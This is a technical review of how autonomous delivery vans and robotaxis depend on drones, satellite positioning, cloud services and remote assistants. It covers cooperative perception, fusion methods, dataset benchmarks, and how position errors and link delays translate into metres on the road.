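# Autonomous vehicles that depend on drones and remote services: security, reliability and certification

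## How a vehicle comes to depend on drones and remote services

A driverless vehicle uses an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the work of a human driver. Most of this system is on board, but some of the information it uses comes from elsewhere. Companies send maps and destinations to their vehicles over mobile networks, satellites supply position signals, and staff in distant offices give guidance when the software cannot interpret a street. Researchers are also trying out drones, small uncrewed aircraft flown by software or a remote pilot, as a way to see over obstructions that block the vehicle's sensors.

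Vehicle sensors sit at about roof height and, however good they are, cannot detect what is hidden behind a lorry or the corner of a building. Hao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition*, name intersections, hidden crosswalks and multi-lane merges as places where a single vehicle's view often leads to poor or unsafe manoeuvres. Outside information can fill such gaps, but the vehicle then relies on an aircraft, a radio link, a server or a person that its manufacturer may not control, and the information can be late, absent or wrong. The harm this causes depends mostly on where the information enters the driving process and what the vehicle could have done without it.

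### The driving loop

An ADS repeats a cycle several times a second as the street around it changes. First, cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The software then estimates the vehicle's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from satellite signals, motion sensors and often a stored map. It predicts where the surrounding cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, plans a path and a speed, and carries out the plan through the steering, brakes and motor. Some designs combine these steps. In one track of the competition that Hao and colleagues ran, a single system had to turn camera images into a planned path for the next five seconds.

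Outside information can enter at nearly every step. The software has to merge a drone's images, or a list of the objects in them, with the vehicle's own sensor data into one estimate, a process called fusion. Satellite signals and map updates feed the estimate of pose. A warning of a closed lane goes to the planner. Dispatch, which picks the next destination, sits above the loop.

The time available differs greatly from step to step. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, divided driving into operational functions that work over milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and tactical functions that work over seconds, such as deciding to overtake. It left scheduling trips and choosing destinations outside the driving task. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation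 (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dropped the time constants and describes each function by what it does. The old figures are still a good guide to where outside help can fit. If news of an event took half a second to reach the vehicle, that delay, or latency, would ruin an emergency stop, matter somewhat when overtaking, and make no difference when choosing the next delivery address.

Engineers also define in advance the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is meant to drive, called its operational design domain. For a delivery van, the domain might be city streets below 40 km/h, in daylight, with no snow. If the van may cross the centre line only when a drone covers the oncoming lane, a working drone has in effect become one of the conditions of the domain. When a situation exceeds what the designers provided for, the ADS should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition,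 a stable state such as parked off the road. According to an industry best practice from AVSC (2023), the vehicle can also ask a remote human for guidance at that point.

### Where the outside information comes from

Vehicles can already exchange sensor data with each other and with roadside equipment by V2X, the general name for radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units, drones or networks. Combining sensor data from several machines into one picture is called cooperative perception. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), who recorded the *V2U4Real* dataset with a car and a drone, argue that cooperation with other vehicles or roadside sensors is limited, because other vehicles see the street from the same low height and roadside sensors are expensive and fixed in place. A drone can see from higher up and move, and its view improved detection in the recordings. But communication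 with a drone has the same general problems as other V2X. Hao and colleagues list lost messages, varying delay and scarce bandwidth, and note that most cooperative driving methods assume an ideal channel or a fixed delay.

Satellite positioning is so common that people forget it is an outside service. Its accuracy is also limited, which matters when two machines compare sensor data. Li and colleagues used high-precision satellite positioning on both the car and the drone, and still had to refine the alignment of the two lidar scans with software and then by hand.

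Cloud services, which run on distant servers, supply maps and assign trips. How much a vehicle depends on them is partly a design choice. According to EVMagz's *Neolix expands autonomous logistics offering with robovan portfolio and AI fleet platform*, the Chinese manufacturer Neolix says its delivery vans navigate using live perception and positioning instead of high-definition maps. A van designed this way still needs to be given a destination.

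Companies describe remote staff more carefully than any other outside source, because the vehicle's legal and technical status depends on what these people do. In remote assistance, a distant human gives advice or permission to an automated driving system (ADS), which continues to drive the vehicle. In remote driving, a distant human directly controls steering, braking or speed. BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes remote driving as performing the driving task in real time, and excludes both that task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. An interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that has to pass an obstacle. A person who uses a joystick and the vehicle's cameras to steer it past is driving remotely, while a person who sends an instruction that the vehicle carries out by itself is assisting.

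Remote workers can give detailed advice. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a robotaxi that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones and requests a worker's help to identify which lane they close. The worker looks at live camera feeds and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, and can rewind the video. In the hardest cases, the worker suggests a path by drawing it. This is close to driving, but it remains assistance because the software checks the path against its own sensor data and can reject it. Similarly, EU law allows a "remote intervention operator" to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle stands still, but not to drive.

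### Three degrees of dependence

A vehicle's dependence on an information source can be judged by removing the source in the middle of a trip. If the vehicle continues the trip with the same manoeuvres, the source was *optional*. If it continues but has to give up some manoeuvre or road, the dependence is *extending*, since the source let the vehicle do more than it could alone. If it cannot continue and has to achieve a minimal risk condition, the dependence is *essential*. The degree of dependence is specific to one source and one task. For a robotaxi, traffic reports might be optional and the stored map essential on the same street.

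A delivery van on a street with one lane in each direction has to use the oncoming lane to pass a lorry parked in its own. If it needs 40 metres for this at 5 metres per second, passing takes 8 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 111 metres. Before pulling out, the van therefore needs to know that roughly 150 metres of road ahead are free of oncoming traffic, and that figure includes no margin. The lorry blocks the van's view of that stretch, which would otherwise be within sensor range, since the lidars on the car that Li and colleagues used have rated ranges of about 200 metres. A drone overhead can see the whole stretch.

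On a wide, straight street, the drone is optional. The van can edge sideways until its own sensors have a clear view past the lorry, then go. The drone's report lets it set off a few seconds sooner, but if the drone has to land, the van can still edge out.

On a narrow street, a van stuck behind a lorry has no room to edge out safely, and its designers do not allow it to enter the oncoming lane without a clear view. A drone can provide that view, so the van depends on it to extend what it can do. If the van loses the drone, it has to wait behind the lorry or request remote assistance, which causes delay and may frustrate everyone behind it.

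Now suppose the operator has bought a cheaper van without long-range sensors, and the drone supplies the van's view of the road for the entire trip. The dependence is essential because the van has to stop when the link drops, whether or not there is a lorry.

A vehicle can also become more dependent on a drone partway through a manoeuvre. If the road bends beyond the lorry and the drone's video freezes when the van is already alongside, the van can no longer wait as it could have a moment earlier. It is in the oncoming lane without a view round the bend, and stopping there is also hazardous. For those few seconds the drone has changed from an extending source to an essential one, even if the design documents list it as a convenience.

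The test removes information but never falsifies it, so it does not measure the harm that false information can cause. An optional source that falsely reports an empty lane can do great damage if the planner trusts it, possibly more than an essential source that goes silent and makes the van stop. Low dependence on a source therefore does not justify checking it less carefully.

Essential dependence exists in commercial use where speeds are low and one company controls the site. In a factory pilot, BMW Group had new cars drive themselves out of assembly "more or less blind", as its project manager put it. Sensors along the route located the cars and detected obstacles, and planning software sent commands over a mobile link. BMW Group now regularly uses the technology in Dingolfing, on a route of more than one kilometre, and in Leipzig. The EU's 2026 amendment similarly allows automated parking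 systems to rely on outside sensors in car parks, at no more than 30 km/h, provided that the "availability, compatibility and security" of the information are ensured.

### Failure, performance limit and attack

Suppose the van on the narrow street pulls out in front of a cyclist because the drone's report showed an empty lane. If the drone's camera froze and the van used a picture three seconds old, the cause is a failure, because something broke. If every part worked as specified but a tree hid the cyclist from above, the cause is a performance limit. If somebody deliberately sent the van a false report, the cause is an attack. In all three cases, the van receives a report showing no cyclist in the lane.

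The 2022 EU regulation separates failures from limits. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. Missed detections, fog and low sun come under hazards "without system faults".

Breakdowns, performance limits and attacks need different remedies. Engineers can measure how often a radio breaks and fit a spare. A spare drone does not help when the same tree hides a cyclist from both drones, so a performance limit calls for a different kind of sensor or a narrower operational design domain. These remedies do little against an attacker, who can choose the moment when an error does the most harm and may be able to corrupt both drones' reports. Past breakdown rates are little help in estimating how likely such an attack is. The type of problem may also be unclear at first. Messages may arrive late because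 of a broken antenna, a crowded network or deliberate jamming, and the van may have to react before anyone knows which.

### What is in service and what is experimental

Remote assistance is routine. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and more than 400,000 rides a week. Agents respond to requests and do not watch vehicles continuously. According to an article carried by BCCCI (2026), the China Communications and Transportation Association counted 47,000 driverless delivery vehicles in China in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 10,000 in 2024. China Daily describes driverless delivery vans that plan routes, detect traffic lights and obstacles, and brake by themselves, so the basic driving happens on board. Dependence on outside services has nevertheless caused problems in commercial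 fleets, including stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan.

Drones that guide road vehicles are at a much earlier stage. Li and colleagues describe their dataset as the first large real-world one for cooperative object perception between a vehicle and a drone; most earlier drone datasets came from simulators. It has 44 recorded scenes of 30 to 80 seconds each and leaves out recordings with lost data. It therefore cannot show how a vehicle would cope with a bad link, although the omission is sensible for training detection software. According to Cerema, the French COPTER project aims to keep a drone moving constantly around an automated vehicle, and the robustness of the link in harsh environments is one of the project's open problems.

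Field trials in which both the drone and the ground vehicle move tend to be small. Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, tested a drone and a ground robot in an outdoor area of 50 by 50 metres. The drone depended on the robot because it had to meet it to recharge before its battery ran out. Software that revised the plan during the mission cut violations of the drone's energy margin from 83% to 20%, a rate that would still be hard to accept above a public street.

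The idea is more than a decade old. Southwest Research Institute, in Texas, applied for the patent *Unmanned ground/aerial vehicle system having autonomous ground vehicle* in March 2015 and obtained it in April 2017. In its central example, a ground vehicle approaches a raised obstacle with a ditch behind it. The vehicle's own sensors cannot detect the ditch, but those of a drone flying ahead can.

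Unusually, the vehicle flies the drone. Cheap drones cannot carry both the electronics for autonomous flight and a useful set of sensors, so the inventors put the computing in the vehicle. The vehicle tracks the drone with its own sensors and works out the drone's position and orientation relative to itself. It then combines the sensor data from both machines into one map, plans a path for each, and sends the drone flight commands over a short-range link such as Wi-Fi. A human needs only a slow, long-range connection to start and end the mission.

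On the scale of three degrees, the drone depends more on the ground vehicle than the vehicle does on the drone. A vehicle that loses the drone still has its own sensors and can proceed more cautiously, so its dependence is extending. The drone's dependence is essential because the vehicle handles all of its obstacle avoidance. If the Wi-Fi link fails, the drone is left in the air with no means of avoiding obstacles, and the patent's description gives no procedure for that case. The system's original use may explain the omission. In a 2017 press release, *SwRI patented technology allows automated vehicles to pilot aerial drones*, Southwest Research Institute said it had developed the system for defence clients whose ground vehicles had to cross extreme terrain. The patent treats the drones as typically expendable, which they would not be over a city street. Ryan Lamm, the first-named inventor,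 told Military Embedded Systems that it was difficult to fit a moving aerial sensor into a ground vehicle's model of the world, citing the delay in updating the model and the drone's rapidly changing position as examples.

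## How a ground vehicle uses what a drone sees

To use a drone's view of the street, a vehicle has to combine it with its own. The drone records images or laser points, estimates its own position and orientation, compresses the data and sends it by radio. The vehicle converts what it receives into its own coordinates, works out which objects both machines have detected, and fuses the two sets of data. Almost all tests of this use simulators or recordings, not vehicles that act on the result in traffic. In these tests, a drone often improves detection substantially, but sometimes it adds almost nothing, and with some methods the vehicle detects objects better without it.

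### Placing an object on the vehicle's map

A point in a drone's lidar scan has three coordinates relative to the drone. The vehicle needs the position relative to itself, so the software goes through a shared world frame, such as metres east, north and up from a fixed point:

w = R p + D

q = Sᵀ (w − V)

Here p is the object's position relative to the drone, and D is the drone's position in the world frame. R is a rotation matrix, a three-by-three table of numbers that describes which way the drone points and how far it tilts. Together, p, D and R give w, the object's position in the world frame. V and S are the vehicle's position and rotation matrix. Sᵀ, the transpose of S, undoes the vehicle's rotation, and the result, q, is the object's position relative to the vehicle.

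Suppose the drone in the lorry example hovers 50 m above the road, 30 m east of the van, and faces north. Its lidar detects a cyclist 3 m in front of the drone, 40 m to its right and 50 m below. East is to the drone's right, so the cyclist is 70 m east and 3 m north of the van. If the van faces east, the cyclist is 70 m ahead and 3 m to the left, in the oncoming lane if traffic keeps right.

Cameras need an extra step because a pixel gives only the direction to an object. The object's position relative to the camera is p = r d, where the camera's calibration gives the direction d but the depth r is unknown. Hao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is Intermediate Fusion All You Need for UAV-based Collaborative Perception?*, find r by assuming that every vehicle is 1.5 m high and taking the point where the line from the camera along d reaches that height. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-SCOPE*,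 instead train a neural network to estimate each object's height, which is easier to estimate than depth because heights in street scenes vary much less.

Using height to estimate an object's position works well only when the camera is well above the object. If a drone's camera is 50 m above an object and 50 m away horizontally, an error of half a metre in the height moves the estimated position by half a metre. For a car's camera at the same horizontal distance but only 1.5 m above the object, the same error moves it by about 17 m. Wang and colleagues therefore use height for drones and roadside cameras, and have the network estimate depth directly for cars.

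All of this relies on the drone's estimate of its own position and orientation, which comes from satellite signals and motion sensors. Hou, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *AGC-Drive*, used that estimate only as a starting point, then ran an algorithm that shifts and turns one lidar scan until it fits the other. They did this while preparing a dataset, but a vehicle in traffic would have to do it in a fraction of a second.

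### Why a drone is harder to fit in than a roadside sensor

A roadside sensor is bolted to a pole, so engineers can measure its pose once and reuse the result. For a drone, R and D change with every frame, partly because a drone with rotors has to tilt to accelerate or to hold its place in wind. On the car that Li and colleagues used for V2U4Real, roll and pitch mostly changed by no more than 2 degrees between consecutive lidar frames, while the drone's changed by up to 10 degrees. At a height of 50 m, a 10-degree tilt moves the point that a downward-facing sensor aims at by almost 9 m. The transformation corrects for this if the drone measures its tilt accurately at the moment of the scan. A one-degree measurement error shifts points below the drone by nearly 0.9 m, which in the example above would move the cyclist's calculated position that far sideways across the road.

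A car's lidar mostly hits doors and bumpers, while a drone's hits roofs. From 50 m up, few of the drone's laser points land on small objects. Li and colleagues ran four standard detectors on each machine's scans separately. All four detected cars and trucks better in the drone's scans, but they detected cyclists worse when the test required a close match in position.

According to *UVCPNet* (2024), most work on merging top-down maps assumes that the machines are identical or differ little in height. In *AGuide*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the mismatch between drone and car in simulation by training the drone's network to produce output that resembles the car's. The outputs became more alike, but the detection score fell from 71.8% to 68.9%, probably because the car's output is a poor example to copy for objects that the car cannot detect. They got 74.9% by training the drone's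 network using the differences between the two outputs, without forcing them to agree.

General-purpose AI models also have trouble with the change between aerial and ground viewpoints. *AeroGround* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that process both pictures and text on questions about paired aerial and ground images from a simulator. The best model answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 93.3% for people.

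### Deciding which objects are the same

Once the drone's detections are in the vehicle's coordinates, the software has to compare them with the vehicle's own. If both machines have detected the same car, the software should merge the two detections. If only the drone has detected the car, the software should add it to the vehicle's map.

Many systems treat two detections as one object if they are closer than a fixed distance. Wang and colleagues point out that this fails at long range, where position errors are larger. The same car may appear twice, or a car that only the drone detected may disappear because the software mistakes it for another car nearby. The system they started from tried to match objects only within 15 or 30 m of the vehicle and passed on everything farther away unmatched, which leads to duplicates. Their version also compares how neighbouring objects are arranged, because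 an alignment error tends to shift a whole group of cars together and leave their arrangement much the same.

### Raw data, features or finished detections

The drone can send its data at three stages of processing. In *early fusion*, it sends raw images or laser points, and the vehicle runs its detector on the combined data. In *intermediate fusion*, the drone's neural network turns the sensor data into features, usually a grid seen from above with a set of numbers in each cell, and the vehicle merges these features with its own. In *late fusion*, the drone detects objects itself and sends a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading and confidence score.

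Researchers usually compare these by average precision. For each detected box, they divide the volume it shares with the true box by the total volume the two boxes cover, and count the detection as correct if the result reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. A box for a car 4.5 m long can be 1.5 m too far forward and still pass at 0.5, but only about 0.8 m at 0.7. Average precision then combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the system reports, over the whole range of confidence settings. A perfect detector scores 100%.

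Li and colleagues compared all three forms on V2U4Real. The scores below are for cars and trucks at a threshold of 0.5, with no communication delay.

| What the drone sends | Data per frame | Validation recordings | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | 3.18 MB | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Features (seven methods) | 0.65 MB | 42.0–56.7% | 29.7–41.9% |
| Finished detections | 0.009 MB | 43.6% | 36.8% |
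| Nothing (car alone) | 0 | 27.5% | 28.3% |

At ten frames a second, this comes to about 250 megabits per second for raw points, 52 for features and 0.7 for detections. On the harder test recordings, raw points did best, and four of the seven feature methods did worse than detections while using about 70 times as much data. The table therefore only partly supports the view of many researchers that features are a good compromise between accuracy and bandwidth.

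Doubling the range of a feature grid quadruples the number of cells, and with it the amount of data to send. Wang and colleagues avoid this by sending one compact set of features per object, so the amount of data depends on the number of objects. Hao, Sun and colleagues reduce the data further by sending only detections, which the receiver's network merges into its own features instead of into a finished list of detections. In a simulation with five drones, this scored 72.1%, about the same as sharing raw data (72.0%) and well above ordinary late fusion (61.0%). But they tested sharing only between drones, not with a road vehicle, and assumed that every drone's position was known exactly.

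How easily the vehicle can check the drone's data depends on the form in which it arrives. With raw points, the vehicle can run its own detector and compare the drone's scan with its own where the two overlap. With a list of boxes, it can check whether its own sensors detect something in the same place and whether the reported size and movement are plausible. But it has no access to the evidence behind a box, so it cannot find what the drone's detector missed. Features are the hardest to check because only networks trained to exchange them can interpret them. Boxes, by contrast, let the drone and the vehicle run different software, which matters if different companies make them.

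None of the three allows a direct check of the area that only the drone can see, which is the area it is there to cover. Detection lists pose a further problem for the van behind the lorry. The van needs to know that the oncoming lane is empty, but a list with no cars in it could mean either that the drone saw an empty lane or that it did not see the lane at all. Hao, Sun and colleagues offer a partial solution. When bandwidth allows, their drones also report areas they classify as empty with high confidence, mainly to help the receiver discard false detections.

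### What three datasets show

In earlier simulated datasets such as *Griffin* (2025), the drone carried only cameras. The three larger datasets below all include lidar on the drone. Gao, Wu and colleagues used a simulator to build AirV2X-Perception (*AirV2X*, 2025). Hou and colleagues recorded AGC-Drive on real roads and described it as the first large real-world dataset of its kind. The following year, Li and colleagues made a similar claim about V2U4Real.

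| | AirV2X-Perception | AGC-Drive | V2U4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Simulated | Real roads | Real roads |
| Size | 6.73 hours | 400 scenes of about 10 seconds; 120,000 lidar frames | 44 scenes; 56,200 lidar frames |
| Machines | 3–5 cars, 3–5 roadside units, 3–5 drones | 2 cars, 1 drone | 1 car, 1 drone |
| Drone's sensors | 64-channel lidar, camera | 32-channel lidar, camera | 128-channel lidar, camera |
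| Drone's flight | Hovering, patrolling a route or escorting a car | Piloted along planned routes | 50 m up, within 100 m of the car |
| Fusion methods tested | 6 | 6 | 9 |

AirV2X-Perception, by Gao and colleagues, tested six feature-sharing methods with cars, roadside units and drones, then without the drones, then with only the cars. At a threshold of 0.5, removing the drones lowered scores by 1.9 to 8.1 percentage points. The score of the best method, HEAL, fell from 45.5% to 42.6% without the drones and to 12.9% with only the cars.

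Drones look much less useful than roadside units in this comparison partly because they were removed while the roadside units still covered much of the same area. Gao and colleagues present drones as a cheaper substitute for roadside units, but they give no results for cars and drones without roadside units, which is the combination a rural road would have.

In a few cases, removing the drones improved results. Without them, HEAL gained 1.5 points at a loose threshold of 0.3 in scenes with patrolling drones, and another method, CoBEVT, gained 2.3 points at a threshold of 0.5 in scenes where drones escorted cars. Gao and colleagues suggest that the drones' data sometimes conflicted with data from the ground.

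The paper also reports that drones help most at night, when removing them lowered HEAL's score by 15 points. This conclusion is doubtful because each of the six methods has the same score for night scenes as for scenes with hovering drones. These are probably the same recordings, so the results cannot separate the effect of darkness from that of hovering. The tests also used lidar, which supplies its own light.

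In AGC-Drive, Hou and colleagues compare two cars alone with two cars and a drone. They average the change in score over thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Adding the drone raised the score by 3.3 points for raw data and by 0.4 to 1.6 points for features, but lowered it by 1.0 point for finished detections. They partly blame the drone's lidar, whose points were too sparse to show objects in detail. They also left the delays and pose errors in the data to keep it realistic.

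Even these small changes are uncertain. The benchmark with the drone uses 200 scenes and the one without it uses a different selection of 400, so some of the difference may come from the scenes rather than the drone.

The gain from adding a drone looks far larger in V2U4Real. On the validation recordings, CoAlign, a feature-sharing method designed to tolerate position errors, scored 56.7%, against 27.5% for the car alone. However, Li and colleagues scored the car against every object that the car or the drone had recorded, including those hidden from the car. On the objects in the car's own scans, the same type of detector scored 67.1%, although over a different area and with a finer grid. Counting hidden objects is reasonable for measuring what the drone adds, but it makes 27.5% a poor measure of how good the car's own sensors are.

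The gain also depends on how good the car's own detector is. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same validation recordings. Their scores at 0.5 for CoAlign and two other fusion methods were within 0.2 points of the originals, but their car alone scored 47.1%, which cuts CoAlign's advantage from 29 points to less than 10. Late fusion, CoBEVT, HEAL and V2X-ViT all did worse than the car alone. Wu and colleagues measured overlap on the ground plan instead of by volume, but this cannot explain much of the difference, since the fused scores hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that they trained the car's detector better. Their own method, AGuide, scored 61.7%, so a drone can still help a lot if the fusion is good.

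Wu and colleagues also found that the simulated and real data give opposite impressions of what the drone contributes. In their simulated dataset, where both machines use cameras, the drone accurately located 12,474 objects that the car did not, and the car located 661 that the drone did not. On V2U4Real, which uses lidar, the drone found only 235 objects that the car did not, while the car found 1,708 that the drone did not. The different sensors probably account for part of this, but anyone relying on the simulated results alone would expect far too much from the drone on those real streets.

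### What detection scores leave out

An average can improve even as the system loses objects it used to detect. Wu and colleagues counted how many of the objects that only one machine had located accurately were still detected after fusion. On V2U4Real, HEAL lost 6.6% of the objects that only the car had found, even at the loose threshold of 0.3. The vehicle would have detected these objects, more than 100 in all, if it had ignored the drone. AGuide lost 2.2% of the car's objects and 11% of the drone's. A vehicle could avoid losing the objects it finds itself by always keeping its own detections, though this would add some false alarms.

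Average precision also weights every object equally, wherever it is. About half of the objects that Wu and colleagues counted on V2U4Real were within 10 m of the car, where the car alone scored 97.1% and no fusion method did better. The drone made the biggest difference between 10 and 30 m. At 20 to 30 m, the car alone scored 12.8% and AGuide scored 50.3%. But the van behind the lorry needs a clear view of roughly 150 m of road, and V2U4Real's scoring stops at 100 m. Between 50 and 100 m, the best methods that Li and colleagues tested scored 33.3% on the validation recordings and 20.6% on the test recordings. This is about twice what the car scored alone, but much too low for deciding whether to pull out.

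The list of true objects in V2U4Real is also incomplete, because it contains only objects that at least one of the two lidars recorded. A system is therefore not penalised for missing something hidden from both the drone and the car. Nor is it penalised for missing a cyclist, because the fusion results cover only cars and trucks. The range of conditions is also narrow. The file names show that all the recordings come from two days in July 2025, and Li and colleagues leave night and bad weather to future work.

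The scores also do not reflect the consequences of a mistake. If the system reports a car that does not exist in the oncoming lane, the van waits for no reason, but if it misses a real one, the van may pull out in front of it. The relevant measure for the van is how often the system misses real cars at the confidence setting the van uses, and an average over all settings does not show this.

Tracking results are somewhat closer to what driving requires, because a planner has to follow objects over time. Li and colleagues counted the objects that the software "mostly lost", which by the usual definition means it tracked them for less than a fifth of the time they were present. With the car's data alone, the software mostly lost 52% of vehicles. The best fusion method reduced this to 13%, but the worst only to 49%.

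Even good tracking in a recording does not show that a vehicle would drive more safely, because the recorded car takes the same path whatever the software detects. On the road, a van that edges forward because of the drone's report changes what its own sensors can detect next, and other drivers react to it. Gao and colleagues say future tests should include this feedback, along with realistic sensor noise and limits on communication.

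## Position errors, delays and gaps in the drone's view

A drone can mislead a vehicle even when nobody interferes with it and every part works. Its heading estimate may be a degree off, or its pictures may arrive a fifth of a second late. Sometimes the vehicle gets no pictures because the drone is charging or the wind is too strong for it to fly. Simple geometry gives the size of the position errors, which can approach the width of a lane on an ordinary street.

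### Turning angles and delays into metres

Suppose a drone measures the distance R to a car correctly but misjudges the direction it is facing by an angle θ. The software then places the car at the right distance along the wrong line. Measured at right angles to the true line, the car's position is off by

e = R sin θ

An angular error of 1° misplaces an object 80 m away by about 1.4 m, because the sine of 1° is about 0.0175. The displacement grows in proportion to distance. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), which describes a simulator for cooperating uncrewed boats, gives the example of a 1.2° error at 200 m, which displaces the object by 4.2 m. An error in the drone's own position shifts every object by the same amount, regardless of distance.

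A lane is roughly 3.5 m wide and a car 1.8 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has about 0.85 m to spare on each side. A sideways error of 1.4 m makes it appear more than half a metre over the line. In the lorry example, the drone hovers 30 m ahead of the van, so the far end of the 150 m stretch is 120 m from the drone. At that distance, a 1° error in the drone's heading shifts the reported position of an oncoming car by 2.1 m. The drone faces along the road, so the shift is across it, and the van's map may show the car on the pavement or in the van's own lane. An error in the van's heading estimate also rotates everything the drone reports around the van, and 1° can add another 2.6 m at 150 m.

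The error from a delay is simpler. An object moving at speed v for a time t travels

e = v t

so a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 3 m from its reported position after 0.2 seconds. That is almost a lane's width, but the direction matters. An oncoming car is 3 m closer than the map shows, which is only 2% of the 150 m that the van needs. A cyclist crossing the street at 5 m/s moves 1 m in the same time, possibly from the kerb into the van's path. For oncoming traffic the wrong angle is therefore the more serious error, and for crossing traffic the delay.

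A timing error can also cause an error in angle. If a drone tilts by 10° in a tenth of a second, as the one in V2U4Real sometimes did, and software pairs a scan with a tilt measured 10 milliseconds (ms) earlier, the angle will be wrong by 1°.

### How late the data arrives

In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a camera drone on two 5G networks and measured the time from when a frame became available on board to when it reached the ground station. On a commercial network in Sivas, Türkiye, the delay averaged 77.5 ms and stayed within 105 ms 95% of the time. On a private network in Trondheim, Norway, the figures were 43.1 and 51 ms. An object moving at 15 m/s would travel about 1.2 m and 0.6 m during the respective average delays. These results do not show that private networks are generally faster, because the commercial route included an encrypted tunnel across the internet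 and the team added no competing traffic to the private network. The Sivas flights were also limited to a range of 100 m and a height of about 25 m.

The commercial network delivered video at an average of 5.6 megabits per second, about half the team's target of 10. That rate is more than enough for the lists of detections in the V2U4Real tests, which need 0.7 megabits per second, but not for the features, which need 52. The network might have been able to carry more, since 5.6 is only the rate the video stream reached.

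The radio link is only part of the delay. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) reports delays for almost 840,000 messages from 14 ground sensors. On average, capturing and processing the data took 52.1 ms and sending the result over 5G took 28.3 ms. About 99% of messages arrived within 100 ms. A camera that takes ten pictures a second adds an average of 50 ms, because the latest picture can be up to 100 ms old when the planner needs it. The commercial drone link, this processing time and the average wait between pictures add up to roughly 180 ms, so the 0.2 seconds in the example is realistic.

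Average link measurements also hide places where the connection is poor. In *6G NeXt* (2026), a ground station steered a drone over a mobile network at a model airfield in Germany. Delay and data rate got worse with distance from the base station and with airspeed, but at some points the link deteriorated in ways that distance did not explain. The team notes that such a point would be critical if the drone needed a command there to avoid a collision. A vehicle waiting for the drone's view has a similar problem, and a signal map based on distance alone would not predict where it occurs.

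### Correcting for the delay

A vehicle can partly correct for a delay if it knows how long the delay was. Each message therefore needs a timestamp showing when the data was captured, and the vehicle and drone need synchronised clocks. Li and colleagues set the computers on their car and drone to satellite time, synchronised the sensors to it electronically, and paired scans taken within 20 ms of each other. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s moves 0.3 m in 20 ms.

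The software can then move each reported object forward to the present, which is called motion compensation. Wu and Bai (2026), in *FFBL-Coop*, use the simplest version:

p′ = p + v Δt

Here p is the reported position, v the object's estimated velocity and Δt the age of the report. The accuracy of the correction depends on the velocity estimate. Wu and Bai's system misjudged velocities by 1.7 m/s on average in a simulated drone test. With an error of that size, the corrected position is off by 0.3 m after 0.2 seconds. Without the correction, the reported position of a car moving at 15 m/s would be off by 3 m.

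The formula also assumes that the object keeps its speed and direction. If a car brakes at 6 m/s², its true position differs from the prediction by half the braking rate times the square of the delay. This is 0.12 m after 0.2 seconds, 0.75 m after 0.5 seconds and 3 m after 1 second. Motion compensation therefore works well for the delays that Mehmood and colleagues measured, but badly when the link stalls.

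Tests on the ground support the idea that accounting for motion reduces the effect of delay. In *CoCam4D* (2026), which uses cooperating cars, a 500 ms delay lowered the detection score by 2.7 points when messages included velocities, but by more than 11 points for two methods that sent features without them. In *CoopTrack* (2025), which combines a car with roadside sensors, the same delay reduced detection accuracy by 15.3%, and a module that predicts motion from timestamps cut the loss to 3.8%.

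*EgoRefine* (2026) notes that most such methods predict the present mainly from the sender's past data, so they miss any change of motion during the delay. It uses the receiving vehicle's current view to guide the prediction. That should help where the two views overlap, but the van cannot see the road behind the lorry. Also, no prediction can include a car that turned into the road after the drone took its last picture.

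### The Griffin benchmark

The most systematic test of these problems for drones is *Griffin*, a simulated dataset with 255 scenes of about 15 seconds each. A car with four cameras and a lidar drives while a drone with five cameras usually flies several metres ahead. The simulator models flight physics, so the drone keeps tilting as it accelerates and corrects for wind of up to 9 m/s. The team kept only objects visible to the car or the drone, then used camera images alone to test how different flight heights, delays, lost data and position errors affected fusion methods.

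Detection scores here are average precision based on the distance between the centres of the detected and true objects rather than on overlapping volume, so they cannot be compared with the V2U4Real scores. The table gives the score for the car alone and how many points each method gained or lost by adding the drone.

| What the drone sends | 25 m | 40 m | 55 m | 20–60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (car alone, score) | 37.5% | 34.1% | 33.5% | 45.9% |
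| Raw images | +23.2 | +16.2 | +14.8 | +12.4 |
| Feature grid (V2X-ViT) | +9.0 | +6.9 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Feature grid (Where2comm) | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.8 | −5.3 |
| Features per object (CoopTrack) | +10.4 | +5.5 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| Features per object (UniV2X) | +4.4 | +0.7 | −1.2 | −5.7 |
| Finished detections | +0.3 | −0.6 | −2.9 | −8.4 |

Every method gained less as the drone flew higher, which the team attributes to objects looking smaller and being harder to detect. When the height varied between scenes, four of the six methods did worse than the car alone, even though the average height was lower than 55 m. The team thinks this happened because the size and position of objects in the images kept changing. The car's own score was also higher in those scenes, which left less for the drone to add. Sharing raw images always helped most, but it required 311 megabytes per second, compared with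 0.12 for CoopTrack and 0.0016 for sharing finished detections.

The operational design domain should therefore include flight height. A drone that has to climb from 25 to 55 m to clear a crane may still send a sharp picture but add much less to what the vehicle detects.

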